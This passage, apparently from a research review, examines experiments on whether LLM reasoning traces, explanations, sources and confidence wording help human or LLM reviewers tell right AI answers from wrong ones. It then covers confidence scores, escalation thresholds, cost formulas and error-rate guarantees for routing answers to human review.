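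On the same assumptions, a reviewer who saw only the answer would also let through 5.4 errors but reject 35.6 good answers. If the trace helped at all in this experiment, it helped people reject fewer good answers, without helping them catch more errors.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the AI's answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements for each reply.

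| Reply | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation. The others did no better than guessing when they had no explanation, and somewhat better with most kinds of explanation. This makes sense if explanations mainly help people who have nothing else to go on. Palod and colleagues write that traces and summaries seemed most helpful on familiar problems, but their results support this only for the summary, and only because it had the lowest false trust (21.4%). The full trace was among the worst displays for people who knew the answer.

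One or two different judgements could change the order in the top row, because its percentages are consistent with as few as 13 judgements for some displays.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. After each problem, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments without seeing R1's reasoning. Finding a trace helpful seems to have been closely tied to believing the answer. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%).

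### Hiring decisions when people knew something the model did not

Some reviewers know less than the model about the subject but more about the case. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants studied ten past decisions, decided whether to hire a candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, both before and after the advice.

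After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. The fit score was the most important of the three scores in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score but less accurate than people with it.

One group saw only an animation showing that the AI was thinking. The others saw either one brief line of reasoning or a longer text with three lines of reasoning.

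| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the fit score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People in every group used their private knowledge of the fit score, agreeing with the AI less often and making more accurate decisions once they had it. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than those who saw none, and they gained less from the extra information. The length of the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed. Over 20 candidates, the fit score led to about 3.6 more correct decisions with no reasoning and 3.0 with extensive reasoning. The differences from the no-reasoning group were statistically significant for both brief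 (*p* = 0.042) and extensive reasoning (*p* = 0.002).

The effect is small but important because it occurred even though people had committed to an answer before seeing the advice and knew exactly what the AI was missing.

Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to reasoning crowding out what people knew. That is probably part of the explanation, since agreement with the AI stayed higher when people should have overruled it more often. But the researchers measured each group's gain from its own accuracy in the first half, and reasoning had modestly raised that accuracy by encouraging people to follow the better-informed AI. This higher starting point may explain part of the shortfall. The agreement figures also combine right and wrong recommendations, so they do not show how often people caught the wrong ones.

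The researchers in this experiment had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning instead of using the raw trace. For the extensive version, they instructed the model to give three reasons supporting the decision, in the first person, as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they required a clear decision and prohibited phrases such as "difficult to decide". The result therefore applies to polished summaries written to support a conclusion, and may not apply to a trace that shows the model's doubts.

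### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Fernandes and colleagues | Palod and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Choose an answer | Accept or reject an answer | Hire or reject a candidate |
| **What people knew** | Enough to attempt the problem | Usually too little to solve it | In the second half, a decisive fact the AI lacked |
| **How often the model was wrong** | Half the time | Half the time | Less often than unaided people at first, more often once they had the extra fact |
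| **Own answer before the advice** | Optional | Only if they said they knew it | Always |
| **Reasoning shown** | Raw trace or summary | Raw trace, summary or post-hoc explanation | Rewritten summary |
| **Result compared with no reasoning** | Lower scores with the trace, no change with the summary | More right answers accepted with the trace, no clear change for wrong ones | Less benefit from the extra fact |

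Relying more on the AI improved people's decisions in the first half of the hiring task, when its judgements were better than theirs, but made their decisions worse once they had better information.

People's prior knowledge also affects what they can learn from a trace. Someone who can't solve a chemistry problem may still notice that a trace contradicts itself or never settles on an answer. That could explain why traces seemed to help Palod and colleagues' participants most on unfamiliar problems. On the LSAT problems, many people could form their own view, and a long trace may have interfered with that.

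The hiring managers' advantage was information that the model never had and so could not include in its reasoning. An adviser who has just spoken to a client has a similar advantage if the client has already contradicted an assumption that the draft relies on.

A trace can also make people more willing to rely on an answer even when they don't agree on what the trace shows. In their study of reasoning formats, Lim and colleagues also asked participants how far they would rely on reasoning that had led to correct answers. The average rating was 4.04 out of 5 for plain step-by-step text and 3.32 for a direct answer. On another set of problems, participants picked the step that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was low for every format, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

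None of the three main experiments resembles a workplace where nearly every draft is right. In such a workplace, the display's effect on how people judge the few wrong drafts matters most, and these experiments measured that effect least precisely or not at all.

### Experiments with experts

Experts might get more from a model's reasoning than non-experts, because they can check it against what they know. The studies that tested experts used prepared cases rather than decisions made during ordinary work.

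The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short case descriptions and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to a diagnosis.

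Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those given the diagnosis without the steps. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

But the three groups did not see the same diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers, and it was right in 80% of cases with the steps and 75% without them. Following the more accurate advice could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

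Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. A regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. When they kept only cases where the model's output was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the steps and 89.6% without them, but the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. They note that this removes cases in which the advice may have mattered most. Even so, the experiment does not firmly establish that reading the reasoning helped.

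Seeing the steps also did not appear to help radiologists catch more errors. Those who saw the steps followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who did not see them followed one 25% of the time when the model's brief accompanying text was correct and 31% of the time when it was not. As in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning may have helped people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

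Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, which was unexpected because seeing alternatives ought to encourage doubt. The model made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the list may not be the cause. But the result is a reason not to assume that showing alternatives has the same effect as showing an argument against the answer.

Explanations also helped in a smaller experiment, *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without step-by-step explanations from an LLM. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. These are averages over all the questions, so they do not show whether people became better at rejecting a wrong explanation.

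Physicians can also be misled by evidence they have inspected themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that showed physicians sources instead of reasoning. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI system's answer to each question with citations to medical texts. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

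| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking whether the sources supported the AI's answer was sensible, because the AI was right on 93% of questions when most of the physicians rating the sources found support and on 66% when they did not. But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

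These figures don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues had no group who saw the AI's answer without sources, and a physician already inclined to accept the answer may have read the sources more generously. The bottom row also contains only 48 decisions, though the difference there is too large to be chance. Unlike most participants in the other experiments, these physicians had relevant training, an answer of their own and the source text in front of them, and they still replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

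## Why traces persuade, and displays that make people check

The dermatology physicians could read the cited sources, yet most gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Access to evidence is therefore not enough to prevent such errors. Some researchers propose that readers respond to an explanation's length or how confident it sounds instead of its content. Others argue that readers skip a check when it takes more effort than it seems worth.

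### Length

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that an LLM's answer was right. In their second experiment, 179 people saw answers with post-hoc explanations of different lengths. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all.

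People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their ratings was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This doesn't quite isolate the effect of length, because a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, one line of reasoning raised agreement with the AI about as much as three did. The presence of reasoning may therefore matter more than the amount, in which case a word limit would achieve little.

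### Tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of the reasoning separately from its quality. Each of 800 people saw one picture of a social situation with a model's moral verdict and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Its wording was hedged ("might", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

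| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny while leaving agreement and trust almost unchanged. But the first column seems to include people who saw sound reasoning, because the average for the flawed versions alone was about 58%, well above any figure in the column. Some of the ten-point drop may therefore come from people wrongly flagging fewer sound explanations. A confident tone made people less willing to report an error, but these averages don't show that it made them worse at recognising one.

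The type of flaw had a larger effect than the tone. People flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of sound explanations. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The result is still worrying, because missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that six models wrote without planted errors. The benefits draft that left out late challenges had the same kind of flaw.

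People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (4.08 vs. 4.21), while those who flagged one agreed less (3.30). Missing the flaw may have led people to accept the verdict, or liking the verdict may have led them to read less critically. The second explanation is especially plausible for moral questions, because people often have an opinion on them before reading any argument.

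### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this by giving 731 people mazes, which can be hard to solve but need no special knowledge. Participants had to pick the correct exit from four, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

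The highlighted route had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. This fits the theory, because following the route takes only slightly less effort than solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one.

The explanation's format mattered too. When the researchers gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

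People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the mazes, solving every maze correctly instead of copying the AI earns an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a quarter of a cent more at the lower rate.

The highlighted route probably did more than make people suspicious, because it also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so people who merely rejected more of them would probably have become less accurate. But the researchers had arranged for every wrong answer to come with a visible fault, whereas an LLM can give a wrong answer with no visible fault in its reasoning. A long trace is also more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to match each sentence to the problem.

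Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computing, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may require a huge search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

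Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance.

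Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to judging a single answer, since a route through a maze is equally easy to check however the AI found it. But some answers have no short proof. A single link may confirm that a client can still challenge a decision, but showing that the client is out of time also means ruling out every exception, which no single passage can do.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

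If people respond to tone, designers could make the tone informative. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In telling correct answers from incorrect ones, these scores had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations, so the probabilities contained information that the explanations did not convey.

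The researchers simulated a display that would say "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "I am sure" when it was high. They took judgements people had already made and kept only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody used the display itself. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with ordinary explanations. The certainty cues tested by Sun and colleagues could not have had this benefit because they carried no information.

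Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because participants usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A supervisor who can look up the rule can make better use of a warning, but the warning will be only as reliable as the score it is based on. The models were also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o).

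### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, after seeing an LLM's answer. The researchers prepared right and wrong answers to every question, each with or without a post-hoc explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the LLM.

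| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so wrong answers often seemed more plausible than right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. But people shown sources without explanations still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

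Although four of their eight answers came with links to sources, 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When people did click, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they had links but ignored them. More careful people may have clicked more often, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures give some idea of how often people leave a second layer unread, even when it contains accurate and relevant evidence.

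Some people also treated the links as a sign of quality without reading them. In written comments, 29 participants said they disagreed with an answer because it had no sources. This shortcut would fail if a tool attached links to every draft.

Sources can also increase confidence in a mistake. When the LLM was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking facts with retrieved passages were more confident than those given an LLM's explanation, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

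Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

The contradictions arose naturally, so the two groups of explanations belonged to different questions, some of which may have been easier than others. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether contradictions also make people reject good answers. Software that points out contradictions might help more readers notice them, but this experiment did not test such software.

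### Traces written for the reader

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make the trace itself easier to check. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, so a reader could judge it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlighted the earlier ones it depended on. Readers could correct a faulty step, and the model would then redo everything after it.

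Eighty people checked the model's answers to four school mathematics problems, two of which were wrong, using either this display or an ordinary step-by-step solution.

| | User-centred trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions the reader's feedback put right | 36% | 60% |

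The new display received significantly higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness, but both measures of performance were lower, though not significantly. The published standard errors suggest that the change in correct judgements could be anywhere from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The last row covers only people who had recognised at least one mistake, which was 13 of the 37 with the user-centred trace and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one. Chance could just about explain that difference. Schröppel suggests that the user-centred trace's length may have cancelled out the benefits of its structure. In a separate test, the user-centred solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, partly because of the hidden tags that the interface needs.

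### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common recommendation is to have people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. In one design, they made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the suggestion only when they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

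Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more. Because the result pools all three designs, it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. People became stricter but may not have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

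Everyone in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues decided first, but those who saw the AI's reasoning still deferred to the AI more than those who didn't. This doesn't contradict Buçinca and colleagues, because the hiring experiment had no group that skipped the first decision. Deciding first may have reduced deference in every group, but it did not stop the reasoning from increasing it.

Committing to a first answer can also make people stubborn. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a conversation in which a participant kept a wrong first answer despite an LLM's correct explanation. Caddy supervisors don't have time to answer every question themselves first, but a team could ask them to do so for a small sample of drafts to see how often they abandon a right answer.

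Asking people to think about a particular claim may help more than asking them to think harder in general. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an LLM's answer.

### LLM judges read traces too

Organisations can also have another LLM, known as a judge, review the output. A judge doesn't get tired, but reasoning can mislead it too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning trace. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which got only 23% right. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published results.

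| Judge | Right answers accepted, without and with the trace | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% and 96% | 50% and 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% and 83% | 30% and 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% and 75% | 45% and 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% and 56% | 29% and 8% |

The trace made Qwen3-8B accept almost every answer. Tu and colleagues report that strong judges were more selective and sometimes used the reasoning to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% with the trace, but the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 62 points to 48. The judge had become much stricter, which raised its accuracy only because most of the answers were wrong. Only DeepSeek-V3.1's gap widened with the trace, by just 5 points.

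Traces could persuade strong judges too. When a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and traces, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the traces. Tu and colleagues suspect that this model's traces look plausible even when they are wrong.

They also tested how much judges depend on fluent text by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into the traces without changing the answers. On a set where 45% of answers were right, GPT-4o accepted 49% of answers with the original traces and only 18% when the irrelevant statements came first, so it must have rejected more than half of the right answers. When the statements came at the end, it accepted 39%.

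These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in six models, including the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. A judge with this weakness would often miss the same errors as the human reviewer it was meant to support.

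Detection of missing steps depended heavily on the instructions. It was 31% with a general request to look for errors. Listing the possible types of error made the judge better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, raising detection to 79% while the share of sound explanations wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations, so it mostly made the judge more likely to flag any explanation.

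### Which remedies improved discrimination

Of the remedies tested on people, links to accurate sources have the clearest evidence of helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. With the links, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Highlighted routes probably had the same effect in large mazes, and wording matched to the model's confidence had it in a simulation.

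Making people decide first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it added effort but no new information, and people accepted fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. People accepted fewer errors when contradictions were visible, but the effect on right answers is unknown. Self-contained steps improved people's opinion of the display but not their judgement.

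## Confidence scores and thresholds that send answers to a person

With every display described so far, a reviewer still has to judge each answer. Confidence-gated escalation reduces the number of answers a person has to review. Software gives each answer a confidence score, releases those above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. An error with a high score therefore reaches the adviser unchecked. The number of such errors depends on where the score comes from and how the team sets the threshold.

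### Where a confidence score comes from

| Source of the score | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A model or API that reveals them | None |
| The model's stated confidence | Text only | A short extra request |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only | Typically 5 to 10 more answers |
| Probe on internal activations | Open weights, and answers labelled right or wrong | Almost none |
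| Second model trained to predict errors | Text only, and many labelled answers | One run of a small model |

If the whole answer is a label such as "yes", the probability that the model gives that token is a natural confidence score. In a longer answer, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on one deadline but split it between "20 March" and "the 20th of March". A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "true" as the score. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers of closed models increasingly hide token probabilities.

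Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 works with any product, but the ratings tend to be too high. Hayes and colleagues compared stated confidence with correctness for 1,953 answers to difficult test questions and found an AUC of only 0.61.

Software measures agreement by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers match. If the answers are sentences, another model has to group them by meaning. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. On 700 hard questions, agreement among ten answers from Llama 3.1-8B had an AUC of about 0.48, and drawing more samples didn't help. On short trivia questions, the same procedure had an AUC of 0.74.

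A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating an answer, to estimate whether the answer is correct. It must be trained on labelled answers, and people who use a model through an API cannot access the activations.

Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio, a second model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on about 32,000 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Its AUC was 0.86 on new questions answered by the same models, compared with 0.65 for the best low-compute alternative. Its AUC averaged 0.81 on answers from thirteen models that were not in its training data.

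Some of that success comes from telling hard sets of questions from easy ones. Pinocchio's input includes the names of the test and the answering model, and its AUC fell to 0.81 when both were removed. Within single tests, its AUC averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. Its AUC would probably be nearer these within-test figures in a service such as Caddy, where the questions are all of a similar kind. Hayes and colleagues also tried Pinocchio on individual reasoning steps, where its AUC was 0.53, so it could not supply the flags for a reasoning-trace dashboard.

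### Ranking answers and getting the numbers right

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the AUC is 1, but a team that escalates only answers below 0.92 would release every error.

Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is easy to repair afterwards by fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the share of answers with that score that were right. A curve that only rises keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve the ranking. Hayes and colleagues' results show this difference between calibration and ranking.

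| Score | AUC (higher is better) | Calibration error, ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

Of the three scores, the recalibrated one matches the models' actual accuracy most closely, but it is of little use for deciding which answers to release. The models got only about half of these questions right, and to match accuracy, a score that ranks answers this poorly has to stay close to that average for nearly all of them, so hardly any answer would pass a high threshold.

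Whether a team needs calibrated scores or only a good ranking depends on how it sets its threshold. A team that has time to check 20% of answers can send the lowest-scoring fifth to reviewers, whatever the actual scores are, so it needs only a good ranking. A team that derives its threshold from costs treats the score as a probability, so it also needs calibration, especially near the threshold.

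A team can use labelled answers to turn a good ranking into usable probabilities. On four open-weight models that were new to it, Pinocchio still ranked answers well (AUC 0.81), but its calibration error was 0.259. Recalibrating on 100 labelled answers cut the error to 0.076. An average error of nearly 8 percentage points may still be too large for a strict threshold, since it is about as wide as the whole range from 0.92 to 1.

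### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, C_err the cost of releasing an error, C_rev the cost of a review, and *d* the catch rate. Releasing the answer costs (1 − *p*) × C_err on average. Reviewing it costs C_rev plus the errors the reviewer misses, which is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × C_err. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Escalate when

(1 − *p*) × C_err × *d* > C_rev

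which is the same as escalating when *p* is below 1 − C_rev / (C_err × *d*).

Suppose a released error costs $50 and a review costs $4. If reviewers catch every error, the team should escalate answers with *p* below 0.92. If they catch half, roughly as participants did in the agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the threshold drops to 0.84. Weaker reviewers should get fewer answers to check because each review prevents less harm for the same $4. If they catch fewer than 8% of errors, no review pays for itself.

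The rule leaves out the cost of correct answers that reviewers wrongly reject. If they reject a share *f* of the correct answers, at a cost of C_rej each, the right-hand side becomes C_rev + *p* × *f* × C_rej. With a catch rate of one half, a rejection rate of 10% and a cost of $10 per wrongly rejected answer, the threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.81.

The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors in every answer. That is doubtful, because an answer may have a low score when the question is hard for everyone. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for the effect. It compares sending answers to the next stage by score with sending the same number at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over all possible numbers sent:

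average gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(AUC₁ − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(AUC₂ − ½)

Here *a* is the share of questions the current model gets right, and *b* is the share the next stage gets right. AUC₁ measures how well the score separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUC₂ does the same for the next stage's answers.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the next stage 90%, and AUC₁ is 0.8. If the score does not predict the next stage's failures, the average gain is 4.8 percentage points. If it predicts them as well as it predicts the model's, the gain drops to 2.1 points, because the next stage also gets many of the escalated questions wrong.

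Bouchard studied chains of models rather than human reviewers, but the formula also applies when a person answers at the next stage. In the experiments, passing low-scoring questions from one model to a second raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons.

### Releasing, reviewing or withholding

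Some answers are so likely to be wrong that they aren't worth reviewing. A design with two confidence thresholds releases answers that score above the upper one, sends those between the two to a reviewer, and withholds those below the lower one.

Suppose that withholding an answer costs $20, because the adviser has to research the question from scratch, and that the $4 review includes correcting any error the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch half the errors, a review costs 4 + 25(1 − *p*) dollars on average, including the cost of missed errors. That exceeds $20 when *p* is below 0.36. The team should therefore release answers above 0.84, review those from 0.36 to 0.84, and withhold the rest. If reviewers caught every error, each review would cost $4 and withholding would never make sense. As the catch rate falls, the range of scores worth reviewing narrows at both ends.

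Hayes and colleagues use two thresholds for a different purpose, to choose the reviewer. High-scoring answers go out automatically, mid-scoring ones go to a junior reviewer, and low-scoring ones go to a senior reviewer. The researchers simulated such a system on their test questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers released automatically | 35% | 43% | 34% |
| Share of released answers that were right | 87.9% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
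| Share of all errors that were released | 9% | 12% | 7% |
| Share of all errors in the lowest tier | 71% | 64% | 74% |

The tiers concentrate the errors well, but more than one in ten released answers was wrong. At $50 per error, each released answer would cost $5 to $6 on average. A review costs $4, so a team whose reviewers caught every error would save money by reviewing these answers too. If reviewers caught only half the errors, releasing the answers without review would be cheaper. The models got only about half of these questions right, so a more accurate model should produce fewer errors in the top tier.

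If people corrected every error in the other two tiers, overall accuracy would be 95% to 96%. Hayes and colleagues report that people would have to review 78% or 79% of the answers to reach 95%, but the figures in the table imply that 57% to 66% would be enough.

They also estimate savings for a medical advice service, assuming a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automatic reply 50 cents. Sending 1,006 answers through the tiers costs $11,654, compared with $25,150 if physicians review them all. The estimate leaves out the harm done by the 26 wrong answers that the system released. The saving is about $520 per wrong answer, so the tiers would lose money if a physician would have caught those errors and each did more than $520 of harm. The questions came from science and general knowledge tests, and no patients, nurses or physicians took part.

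### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A team with labelled answers doesn't have to trust the score's numbers at all. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose a threshold so that the error rate among released answers stays under a set limit. In their experiments, an LLM judge picks which of two texts people would prefer, and its verdict counts as right if it agrees with most of the human annotators. The procedure has four steps:

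1. People label a random sample of cases. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Software scores every case and starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
3. It counts the errors among the labelled cases above the threshold and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
4. If that upper limit is within the target, it lowers the threshold and repeats step 3. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

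For *n* labelled cases above the threshold, *k* of them errors, the upper limit is the largest rate *R* for which

P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer in *n* cases if the true rate is *R*, and δ is the risk of failure the team accepts. Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released answers will be within the target.

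Suppose the target error rate is 10% and 200 labelled cases lie above some threshold. With 12 errors, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails. Stricter targets need more labelled cases. Even with no errors found, it takes 22 cases to establish a rate below 10% and 230 to establish one below 1%.

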